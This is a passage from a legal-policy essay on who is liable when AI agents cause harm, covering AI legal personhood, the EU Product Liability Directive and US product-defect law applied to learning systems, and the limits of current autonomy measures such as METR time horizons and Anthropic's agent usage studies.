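Compensating victims would require fictional personhood at most. Legal identity would get in the way, since a company presumably couldn't own an agent with a right not to be enslaved, and a court could hardly order the deletion of one with a right to life. Alexander and colleagues think the law will struggle to treat some advanced future systems as objects, for example if people want to marry companion robots or leave them money. But they accept that courts may be able to manage today's liability cases without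 making AI a person. List would grant AI systems legal personhood only if this served human beings and others who matter in their own right, and he doubts that it would while the systems' autonomy is limited.

### Operational agency

A court can examine an AI agent's behaviour as evidence about human fault without making the agent a defendant. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method for doing this and rejects AI personhood, which Idaho and Utah have banned by statute.

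A court using this method would consider the goals the system pursued in place of intent, its ability to predict consequences in place of foresight, and its safeguards in place of the standard of care. The court would then diagram how developers, deployers, users and AI systems influenced one another, and use the diagram to divide fault among the humans and organisations.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's logs showed an instruction to clear every invoice by morning, a note that the supplier's bank details had changed, and no safeguard that paused payments to new accounts. The instruction and the missing safeguard would be useful evidence because somebody chose them. The note would be less useful because it shows that the agent recorded a warning sign at three in the morning, when nobody at the company was awake to read it. It would count against the company only with further evidence, such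 as similar notes in earlier logs that nobody had checked.

Inferring human intent from a system's goals is even riskier, because training can give a system goals that nobody wanted, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. The method therefore works best for finding decisions that people made and recorded. If those decisions were all reasonable, it identifies nobody at fault, and the client has to find another way to recover the money.

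### Suing the invoice agent

Suppose the law made the bookkeeping agent a legal person, and the client sued it and won $100,000. The agent can move money between other people's accounts but has none of its own, so the client would recover nothing. If the claim against the agent replaced the claim against the company, the client would be worse off.

A legislature could require the company to set aside a fund for the agent. If the fund held $40,000, the client would still be $60,000 short and would probably sue the company for the rest. If the law allowed the suit, the company would pay the whole sum, partly through the fund. Otherwise, the client would bear a $60,000 loss that the company would have borne if the agent were not a legal person.

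Compulsory insurance could cover the full amount, but the company would pay the premiums and the insurer would pay the client, so the agent would contribute nothing. Britain's 2018 law on self-driving cars already relies on insurers in this way without treating the car as a person. A similar scheme would largely answer Papakonstantinou and de Hert, because the client could claim from one insurer instead of pursuing several companies. A public register could list each agent's insurer.

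Insurance has problems of its own. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies warned that compulsory insurance could keep useful new technologies off the market, because insurers may refuse to cover risks they have too little experience to price. Liability insurance also pays only when somebody is legally liable. Strict liability in Europe, like product liability, typically excludes purely financial losses, so a scheme copied from motor insurance might not help the client. The reply to List suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would pay injured patients without anyone being liable. Lawmakers could extend this to financial losses, but would have to decide which losses qualified.

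Another option is to change the liability rule. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed that a firm using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for the technology as it would be for the human. Courts would compare the technology's performance with what they expect of a person or, once the technology outperforms people, with similar systems the firm could have used. The firm could then be liable even though software can't legally commit a wrong. A careful clerk would have noticed the changed bank details, so the company would owe the client $100,000 even if nobody there deserved blame. The company's liability would depend on the agent's mistake, but the agent wouldn't have to be a defendant or own anything.

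Legal personhood is more useful when an agent has no owner, as in Leibo and colleagues' example. No owner can buy insurance or be liable as an employer would be, so the agent's own money may be all that is available to compensate a victim. A court would still have to find and freeze that money, and legal personhood doesn't help it do either. The Expert Group recommended backing up compulsory insurance with a compensation fund for harm from unidentified or uninsured technology, similar to the schemes that pay victims of uninsured drivers. Such a fund could pay a victim even if the agent had spent all its earnings on servers.

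## Product liability when the product keeps learning

A victim has little need to sue an AI system if she can recover her losses from the company that made it. Product liability often lets her do this without proving that the company was careless. But lawmakers and courts developed it for things like ladders and kettles, while some AI systems keep learning after they are sold.

Makers have a decent argument against liability for what a system learns later. The customer supplies the data and decides how long the system keeps learning from it, and the maker may never see the results. Matthias thought that makers lose control of such machines, and Sparrow compared their programmers to the parents of grown children. But a maker, unlike a parent, decides what its product can learn from and how much its behaviour can change. It can often charge more for a product that adapts, too. Since nobody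 has to prove fault, the dispute is mainly about who should pay when the customer's data brings about a risk that the maker built into the product.

### A defect at the moment of sale

Traditional product liability depends on the condition of a product when it left the maker. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes a European product liability claim as one for a defect that was present when the product reached the market. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A ladder maker is liable if a rung was already cracked when the ladder left the factory, but not if the owner weakened it later by drilling holes.

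When a learning system causes harm, people can often describe the failure in two ways. They can say that the product was fine when sold and went wrong later, which gives the maker a defence, or that it was defective all along because it was able to go wrong like this. The second description is reasonable. A ladder made of wood that rots within two years will hold anyone's weight on the day of the sale, but few people would call it sound. The comparison is imperfect because the maker can test how the wood will age, whereas what a system learns depends partly on data that only the customer has.

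Even a victim with the better argument may struggle to prove it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots, and asked what an expert would find hard to show even if the defendant cooperated and handed over its documentation, training data and logs. They concluded that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof.

### The European directive

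The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does this and changes what counts as a defect. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (The EU corrected this date in May from 9 December.) The old law still governs earlier products.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now treats software as a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory passages at the front, this applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the Directive does not cover bad advice in an e-book. It is less clear how a court would treat a chatbot whose only fault was a wrong answer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity,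 but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data, so the bookkeeping client still isn't covered.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. But recitals guide courts without binding them as the articles do, and the article on defects makes learning only one circumstance among several. A learned mistake is therefore not automatically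 a defect. Still, a manufacturer can't make a dangerous product acceptable by listing everything that might go wrong with it.

The Directive also extends how long manufacturers are responsible for a product. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through another firm. Courts may consider how safe the product was when that control ended. For software that customers rent by the month, control could last until the day they stop using it. Britain's law on self-driving cars likewise gives a company duties that continue after the sale.

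Control matters most for the later-defect defence, which normally lets a maker escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. The maker loses this defence if the defect is due to something still within its control, such as the software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. This exception doesn't mention learning, but it probably covers learned changes because they are changes in the software. If so, a maker that runs its system on its own servers can almost never use the defence.

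Makers keep another defence, for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. It resembles Matthias's point about unpredictability but is much narrower. The defence fails if anyone could have known of the defect, including outside researchers whose work the maker never read. A maker that can't predict a particular error may also still be able to discover that its product tends to make errors of that type.

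Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market. Under the recitals, however, a product counts as newly marketed if continuous learning has substantially modified it. This would start a new ten-year period and might bring some older systems under the new law. Unless other safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its original risk assessment, and also raises the level of risk or alters the hazard. A maker that foresaw the change can therefore deny that it was substantial, but can then hardly argue that the danger was impossible to discover.

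### Evidence and presumptions

A victim who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets, but it can also make the maker compile scattered records into something a non-specialist can follow. The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. One example of such a breach in the recitals is a product that can't log its own operation when the law requires it to.

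Once a victim has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her harm if the harm is typical of such defects. The court also presumes a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and a claimant can rely on this presumption without explaining how the AI system works. The maker can rebut these presumptions, but to do so it may have to explain a system that it doesn't fully understand.

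### Which countries are ready

An EU directive requires governments to change their national law, and a victim generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to do this for the Product Liability Directive, and many looked likely to miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no progress that the firm could find.

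Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In Austria, the justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Until a late country passes its new law, its courts will have to interpret the old one in line with the Directive as far as they can, and some victims may have to sue the state for missing the deadline.

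Even countries that meet the deadline will have different rules. Reed Smith reports that Finland will deny makers the defence for undiscoverable defects, as it has long done, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that might make the presumptions for complex cases easier to obtain. Member states may vary the defence, but the Directive doesn't expressly let them vary the presumptions, so courts may have to decide whether that wording is allowed.

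### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Product liability covers makers and others who supply a product. It normally doesn't cover a hospital or a bookkeeping company that used the product badly, so the victim has to prove that the organisation was at fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some circumstances would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. The proposal was not limited to injuries and damaged property, so it could also have helped people with purely financial losses.

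The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). So victims now get more help against the maker of an AI system than against the organisation that ran it, which could lead them to sue makers over mistakes that were mainly the operator's.

The new product rules also leave out harm during testing, because they apply only once a product has reached the market or entered service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes how recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over harm before commercial release. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right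 Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, Stanciuc reports. But the AI Act works mainly through regulators and fines, and it gives victims no right to compensation.

### American tests for a defective design

The United States has no general federal product liability statute. Each state has its own law, and most states' courts use one or both of two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, and the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

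The consumer-expectations and alternative-design tests for defects are both hard to apply to AI. Ordinary consumers may have no settled idea of how safe a new kind of software should be. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that showing an alternative design for a complex AI system can be a huge task and is sometimes impossible. This may be slighteasier for a learning product, because one obvious alternative is the same product with its learning switched off or restricted. The maker would probably reply that a frozen product also gets worse as its surroundings change, so the jury would have to compare the mistakes that learning causes with those it prevents.

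It is also unclear whether juries should compare a machine with a careful person or with other machines. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recount a 1957 case about a pedestrian who crossed a road improperly. The court remarked that a driver, however efficient, is not a mechanical robot. They follow the legal scholar David Vladeck in taking this to imply that a robot driver would have to meet its own safety standard.

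Plaintiffs can also argue that the maker failed to warn of a foreseeable danger. In many states this duty can continue after the sale, so a maker that learns that several customers' systems have drifted may have to warn its other customers. This continuing duty fits learning products better than any other part of American law, though a warning helps only if the customer can do something about the danger.

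### Garcia v. Character Technologies

These tests apply only if software is a product. American companies have often argued that product liability doesn't cover their software because it is a service or consists of ideas and expression. In the many lawsuits over social media addiction, plaintiffs challenged design choices such as endless scrolling, notifications and weak age checks, rather than what users posted. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the best-known chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, as applying the same reasoning to generative AI.

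Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia argued that the companies should be strictly liable for harm to minors from foreseeable use of their products, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Her other claims included negligence.

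In May 2025, the judge refused to dismiss most of the case. She accepted that the app could be a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) slightly overstates the ruling on speech in its headline. The judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, as it had long barred similar claims against other media. FIRE calls the judge's analysis of the issue cursory.

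In January 2026, before a jury had heard the case, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle it and several others, and the court filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects litigation to continue for a long time.

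*Garcia* therefore shows that a product liability claim over an AI system can survive a motion to dismiss, but not that it can win, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. The case also concerned the chatbot's original design, so it offers little guidance on behaviour that a system learns after the sale.

Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat them as products and create a federal right to sue over defects. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the developers published enough about how the systems work and where they fail. Neither bill appears to have become law. Lawmakers proposed further safeguards for AI in the summer and early autumn of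 2026, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*.

### A triage tool that changes after the sale

Suppose that in 2027 a hospital buys a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency after reading their notes. In tests before the sale, it put 95 of every 100 heart attack patients in the most urgent group. After installation, it keeps learning from the hospital's records. Ambulances in this city take obvious heart attacks straight to a specialist centre, so most people who walk into this hospital with chest pain have something minor. The tool gradually ranks chest pain lower, and after eight months it puts only 80 of every 100 heart attack patients in the most urgent group. A woman with chest pain and nausea waits four hours and suffers permanent heart damage.

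The tool's maker might have caused the change through an update. Suppose an update in the fifth month made the tool give more weight to recent patients, and the tool then adapted too quickly. Under the European rules, the maker can't argue that the defect arose after the sale, because its own update produced it. The maker could be liable even if it tested the update carefully. An American patient would also have a fairly strong claim, since she could point to the version before the update as a safer alternative design that the maker had already built and sold. But if the tool had gone through the most demanding federal approval process for medical devices, federal law could block most of her claims against the maker.

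Now suppose there was no such update, and the hospital's settings caused the change. Staff complained about too many urgent alerts, so a manager reduced them using a slider the maker had provided. In Europe, the patient could argue that reducing alerts is a foreseeable use, and that a safe tool wouldn't let anyone reduce them so far. If the court agreed, the hospital's part in the harm wouldn't lower what the maker owed her, though national law might let the maker recover some of the money from the hospital.

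The result would be different if the hospital's engineers had rewritten the tool to remove a safeguard without the maker's consent. If that was a substantial modification and the hospital then put the altered tool into service, the law would treat the hospital as its manufacturer. If instead the tool was reasonably safe and the manager used the slider carelessly, the patient would have to prove an ordinary negligence claim against the hospital, without the help the AI Liability Directive would have given her.

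In the United States, a jury would probably divide the fault, and state rules would then determine who paid. Suppose the harm was $1 million and the jury put 60% of the fault on the hospital and 40% on the maker. Some states would limit the maker to $400,000, while others would let the patient collect the full sum from either defendant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a compromise in which only a defendant with a majority of the fault can owe everything. Under that rule, the patient could collect the full $1 million from the hospital but only $400,000 from the maker. The maker could owe the full amount if the jury put 51% of the fault on it instead.

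The hardest case is when the maker sent no update, the hospital changed no settings, and the tool learned from the patients who came in. The maker would say that it sold a safe tool. In Europe, the patient has two good answers. The first is that the tool was defective from the start because nothing stopped it from learning to ignore chest pain. The second is that if the maker could send updates, the tool was still within its control, so it should have corrected the drift. The maker would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem. Fernández Llorca and colleagues noted in 2022 that AI systems often perform poorly when the data they are used on differ even slightly from their training data, and hospitals don't all see the same patients.

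An American patient could make a similar argument about the original design. She could argue that the maker should have prevented the tool from lowering the priority of certain symptoms, or built in a monthly test on a fixed set of cases, with an alert if the score fell. She could also argue that the maker should have warned the hospital to check for drift. These arguments are reasonable, but she would have to persuade a court that the tool is a product and pay experts to support her alternative design, all without the presumptions available in Europe.

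### Proving that the change mattered

To link her missed diagnosis to the change in the tool, a patient has to show more than that the tool got worse, because the original version also missed some heart attacks. Suppose that out of 100 heart attacks, the original would miss 5, and the changed tool misses those 5 and 15 others. The change caused 15 of the 20 misses, or 75%. An American patient normally has to show that her account is more likely than not, so this figure could be enough.

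But if the tool had slipped only from 95 to 92, the change would account for three misses in eight, or 37.5%. If the statistics were the only evidence, every patient it missed would lose, including those the original would have caught. In Europe, a court would first have to decide whether such a small decline made the tool defective. If it did, the court would probably presume that the defect caused the missed heart attack, and the maker could try to rebut that presumption with the same 37.5% figure.

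A much better test would be to give the woman's notes to the version that the hospital bought and see where it ranks her. This requires a copy of that version and a record of the information the tool had about her that night. A system that overwrites itself as it learns may leave neither, and a court can't order a maker to hand over a copy that no longer exists. The presumption against products that lack legally required logs should encourage makers to keep such records, but it applies only where another law requires the logs. Stanciuc notes that EU lawmakers have delayed a core part of the AI Act, the obvious place for logging rules.

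### Where the maker's liability ends

Some makers do lose control of their products. Suppose the company sold the triage tool outright to run on the hospital's own computers, with no means of updating it. The company had limited what the tool could learn and tested those limits on data from many hospitals. Three years later, the tool fails in a way that no expert in 2027 could have discovered. The company would have a good defence in most of Europe, and an American plaintiff would struggle to name a better design that was available at the time of the sale. But a drug company whose pill had an undiscoverable side effect could say much the same, so the defence doesn't depend on the product's ability to learn.

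Learning therefore seems to leave the maker's responsibility mostly intact in principle, but makes it harder to prove. In Europe, the new presumptions should make up for much of this difficulty, although no court has yet applied them to a learning system. In the United States, a claim that ought to succeed could fail for lack of proof.

A maker that let its tool learn from anything and never checked the results would deserve blame even if the woman couldn't prove her case.

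The European rules also give makers a reason to give up the ability to update their products. That ability keeps a product within the maker's control, so giving it up could limit the maker's liability. Other safety rules may prevent this for some products. Where they don't, a hospital could end up with a tool that keeps learning but that nobody can repair.

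## Whether autonomy can be measured well enough to assign responsibility by it

A court can decide whether a triage tool was defective without knowing how autonomous it was. But if the law reduced an operator's responsibility as autonomy increased, the hospital, or the bookkeeping company with its overnight agent, would have to show how autonomous its system was when the harm occurred. The other side would need a way to check that claim.

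The SAE levels provide something like this kind of measure for cars, but software agents have no measure of autonomy that everyone accepts. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed ways of evaluating agents and found that researchers don't agree on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which is close to capability autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, which is closer to granted autonomy. Because these definitions describe different properties, a measure that works well for one can work poorly for the other.

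### Observing agents in use

One way to measure autonomy is to observe what people let agents do. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over the months in which the very longest turns nearly doubled in length.

Even the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects that many new users changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work. Neither explanation involves anyone trusting the agent less. Turn length also depends on speed, and Anthropic sells a fast mode that makes the same model produce output 2.5 times as quickly. Using it would make an agent look less autonomous by this measure, though nobody would be supervising it more closely.

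Experienced Claude Code users gave up control as measured by Anthropic's count of approvals, but supervised more actively than beginners as measured by its count of interruptions. Part of the difference between experienced users and beginners may be unrelated to trust, since Claude Code asks for approval by default and experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

A low number of human interventions is ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because they had less to correct, but the same fall at another firm could mean that people had stopped paying attention.

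Anthropic took 998,481 tool calls from customers' software, each a single request by a model to use a tool, for example to search a database or send a message. Claude rated the autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently. Groups of calls that made cryptocurrency trades averaged 7.7, while those that retrieved medical records for users averaged 3.2.

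Anthropic treats these scores as useful for comparing actions with each other, not as precise measurements. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a human in the loop in some way, but manual checks showed that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. It could also miss human involvement, because a customer's staff might review the agent's work in software that Anthropic can't see. And Anthropic had no reliable way to join separate calls into sessions, so it couldn't tell how many steps the agent had taken before a given call.

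A follow-up in June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. This measure is more useful for assigning responsibility than turn length because it separates the person who sets a goal from whoever chooses the method. However, these shares don't show which decisions mattered. If the bookkeeping agent decided not to phone a supplier, that would count as one execution decision among many.

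The June study excluded sessions that ran without a person taking part, which Anthropic acknowledges are a substantial share of activity. It would therefore not cover the overnight arrangement, even though overnight runs give operators the strongest reason to argue that they weren't in control.

Some companies also report on AI's role in their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a six-level scale for how far AI automates research tasks. On that scale, Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work and is not fully autonomous in any part the company measured. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring similar reports. Such figures could help a regulator follow the trend, but Anthropic has published only aggregate shares, and a court would need to know who was directing the task that went wrong.

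### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the time for tasks without reliable human results. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human expert needs.

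A simple form of the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of succeeding. If h is two hours and b is 1, its chance on a four-hour task is one in three.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but by May 2026 it was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed the horizon doubling every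 four months, and the update found some abilities still improving exponentially. The update added tasks that would take people far longer and others that require more judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

A time horizon of two hours means that an agent has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, and METR specifically rejects the idea that the horizon is the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Nobody approves or interrupts the agent during the test, so the result can't reflect how closely a user supervises it. The time horizon therefore measures capability autonomy, and task difficulty in particular.

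Anthropic warned against comparing METR's figures directly with its own because they measure different things. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of nearly five hours, which is the time a person would need to do the work. Anthropic measured how long the agent actually ran, and found that only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

The exact horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But if the human completion times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

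Equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't represent equal increases in ability, either. Fithian (2026) calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Researchers can still use horizons to follow progress, but these problems would be serious for a law that changed who was liable once an agent's horizon passed 24 hours.

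### Reading an agent's code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried to score an agent's autonomy by examining its orchestration code, which connects a language model to its tools and determines when the system asks a person for input. This is cheaper than running the agent and avoids the risk that a test will do damage. They hoped such measurements would help clarify liability between users and developers.

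They scored applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents, on five attributes. Two concern impact: what actions the system can take, and how well its surroundings are sealed off from other computers and the internet. The other three concern oversight: whether developers fix in advance how the system's components interact, how often the system consults a person, and how well users can see what it's doing. They graded autonomy on each attribute as lower, middle or higher. The grade for consulting a person depends largely on one setting, where "always" means lower autonomy, "terminate" means middle, and "never" means higher.

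Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight received the higher grade for actions, mostly because they could run arbitrary code, and seven received it for rarely or never consulting a person. Cihon and colleagues measured the researchers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for consultation, which they considered substantial, but only 0.47 for how well users could see the system's work and 0.30 for the actions it could take. Developers can add their own tools, and it is hard to work out from the code everything those tools allow.

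Agreeing on a system's setting also doesn't establish how autonomous the system is. One component of an application may consult a person while the others act without asking. Cihon and colleagues wonder whether an agent that asks for approval only after trying several tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click, and suggest that the answer may depend on what the person is approving.

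Code inspection nevertheless has an advantage in court because it measures granted autonomy as the developer or deployer wrote it down. If the company keeps old versions, an expert can examine the settings in force on the night of the payment. But the code won't show whether anybody read the requests for approval.

### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies agents by what is left for the user to do. At Level 1, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At Level 2, the user and agent collaborate, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At Level 3, the agent leads and consults the user about preferences and expert questions. At Level 4, the user only approves important actions or helps when the agent gets stuck. At Level 5, the user can only watch or use an emergency off switch.

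*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses the same scale to describe agents already on the market, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to help sort a company's internal agents by risk. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead uses two scales, one for what an agent can do and another for how much its organisation allows it to do. An agent's capability informs its level of permission but doesn't determine it. Separating the two makes it harder to pass off a capable agent as an unsupervised one.

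The essay on autonomy levels proposes an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at Level 5. If it fails, a user gives it Level 4 help, such as approving or rejecting its actions. The user becomes more involved each round until the agent passes, and the tester assigns a level based on the help it needed.

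This procedure partly measures capability, even though the essay distinguishes autonomy from capability. Suppose the bookkeeping agent handles 1,000 test invoices correctly, except for four forged ones that it pays. It passes alone and is at Level 5 if the pass mark is 99%, but at 99.9% it needs a person to reject the forgeries, which puts it at Level 4. The agent's level therefore depends on the pass mark the tester chooses, and neither result shows whether anyone was supervising the agent when it paid the $100,000.

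### Scoring the three invoice arrangements

The bookkeeping company uses the same agent whether a clerk approves each payment, monitors payments on a screen or leaves the agent to run overnight. The measures rank these arrangements differently.

| Measure | Approval | Monitoring | Overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn length | Short | Long | Long if there are many invoices |
| Full auto-approval | No | Yes | Yes |
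| Interruptions | Few | Some | None |
| Model-assigned score | Low if the approvals are visible | Higher | Probably highest |
| Time horizon | Same | Same | Same |
| Consultation setting in the code | Lower | Middle | Middle or higher |
| User's role | Level 4 | Level 3 or 5 | Level 5 |
| Assisted evaluation, 99.9% pass mark | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

Turn length gives the expected order only if the overnight agent has plenty to do. If 20 invoices arrive one evening and it pays them in ten minutes, it will look less autonomous than an agent that a clerk watches for an hour during the day. Auto-approval doesn't distinguish the monitored agent from the overnight one, because nobody approves payments in either case. Counting interruptions does, but it gives similar results for the overnight agent and an agent that needs approval for every payment, because a clerk who approves each payment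 has little need to interrupt and a clerk who is asleep can't.

If a model scored tool calls, its scores would probably reflect that the overnight agent chooses more of its own steps, but they might not reflect that the clerk watches the screen during the day. If the clerk gave her approvals in the bank's software rather than in the agent's, the scores might not account for those either, and the approval arrangement would then score too high for autonomy.

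Code inspection works well for the approval arrangement because the program has to wait for the clerk. But monitoring and overnight running could use identical code, including a working stop button, and differ only in whether the clerk was there to press it.

The user-role scale produces the oddest ranking. Approval is Level 4, the second-highest level, because the agent does the work and the clerk only signs off payments. If the monitoring clerk can pause the agent, correct it and let it continue, her role is closer to a Level 3 consultant's, which makes monitoring less autonomous than approval. If she can only shut the agent down, monitoring is Level 5, the same as running overnight. The time horizon can't distinguish the arrangements.

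### Measuring the power to prevent harm

If responsibility follows control, the clerk's responsibility depends on how likely she was to notice the forged invoice and stop the payment. Auto-approval and the consultation setting come closest to measuring this. They show whether she had a formal opportunity to refuse, but can't show whether she had enough time and information to use it.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing directly whether people review an agent's actions or approve them as a formality. If approval is a formality, the paper treats the agent's real autonomy as higher than its settings indicate. Evidence of real review includes how long people take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject one. Testers can also put incorrect but harmless proposals in the queue to see whether reviewers notice them, blocking the proposals before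 they take effect. For agents that hand work to people only at certain points, the paper proposes measuring how long a person takes to respond and then to gain competent control.

Suppose an auditor puts 20 forged invoices into the clerk's work over a month and blocks the payments at the bank. The clerk catches 3 of the forgeries when she approves 400 payments a day. She catches 14 when she instead monitors a screen that highlights changed bank details, with a ten-minute delay before any money moves. In this example, she can prevent much more harm by monitoring, although the system counts as more autonomous under that arrangement by both auto-approval and the code.

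Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve less and interrupt more suggests that such cases could occur, but doesn't prove it, because the study counted interruptions, not the mistakes that users prevented. Programmers also have an easier job than the clerk. They can run code to see if it works and undo many mistakes, whereas she may need to phone a supplier to check, and can't recover money paid to a fraudster.

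People also tend to supervise agents less as work becomes more complex. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve every action in long chains of work. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. A firm that followed this advice might score higher on autonomy while keeping its best chances to prevent serious harm. For example, it could let the agent match invoices freely but require a phone call before any large payment to a new account.

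Users must also know when to act. Lassiter and Bent cite research in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. A test of the clerk's power should therefore give her only the instructions and warnings she normally has, without telling her what to look for.

We could test the clerk accurately and still learn little about the company, which chose her workload and the agent's settings. Her chance of stopping the payment might fall from 70% to zero when the agent runs overnight, but the company could still have kept the agent from running at all. A measure of autonomy can therefore support blaming the clerk less, but it doesn't excuse the company.

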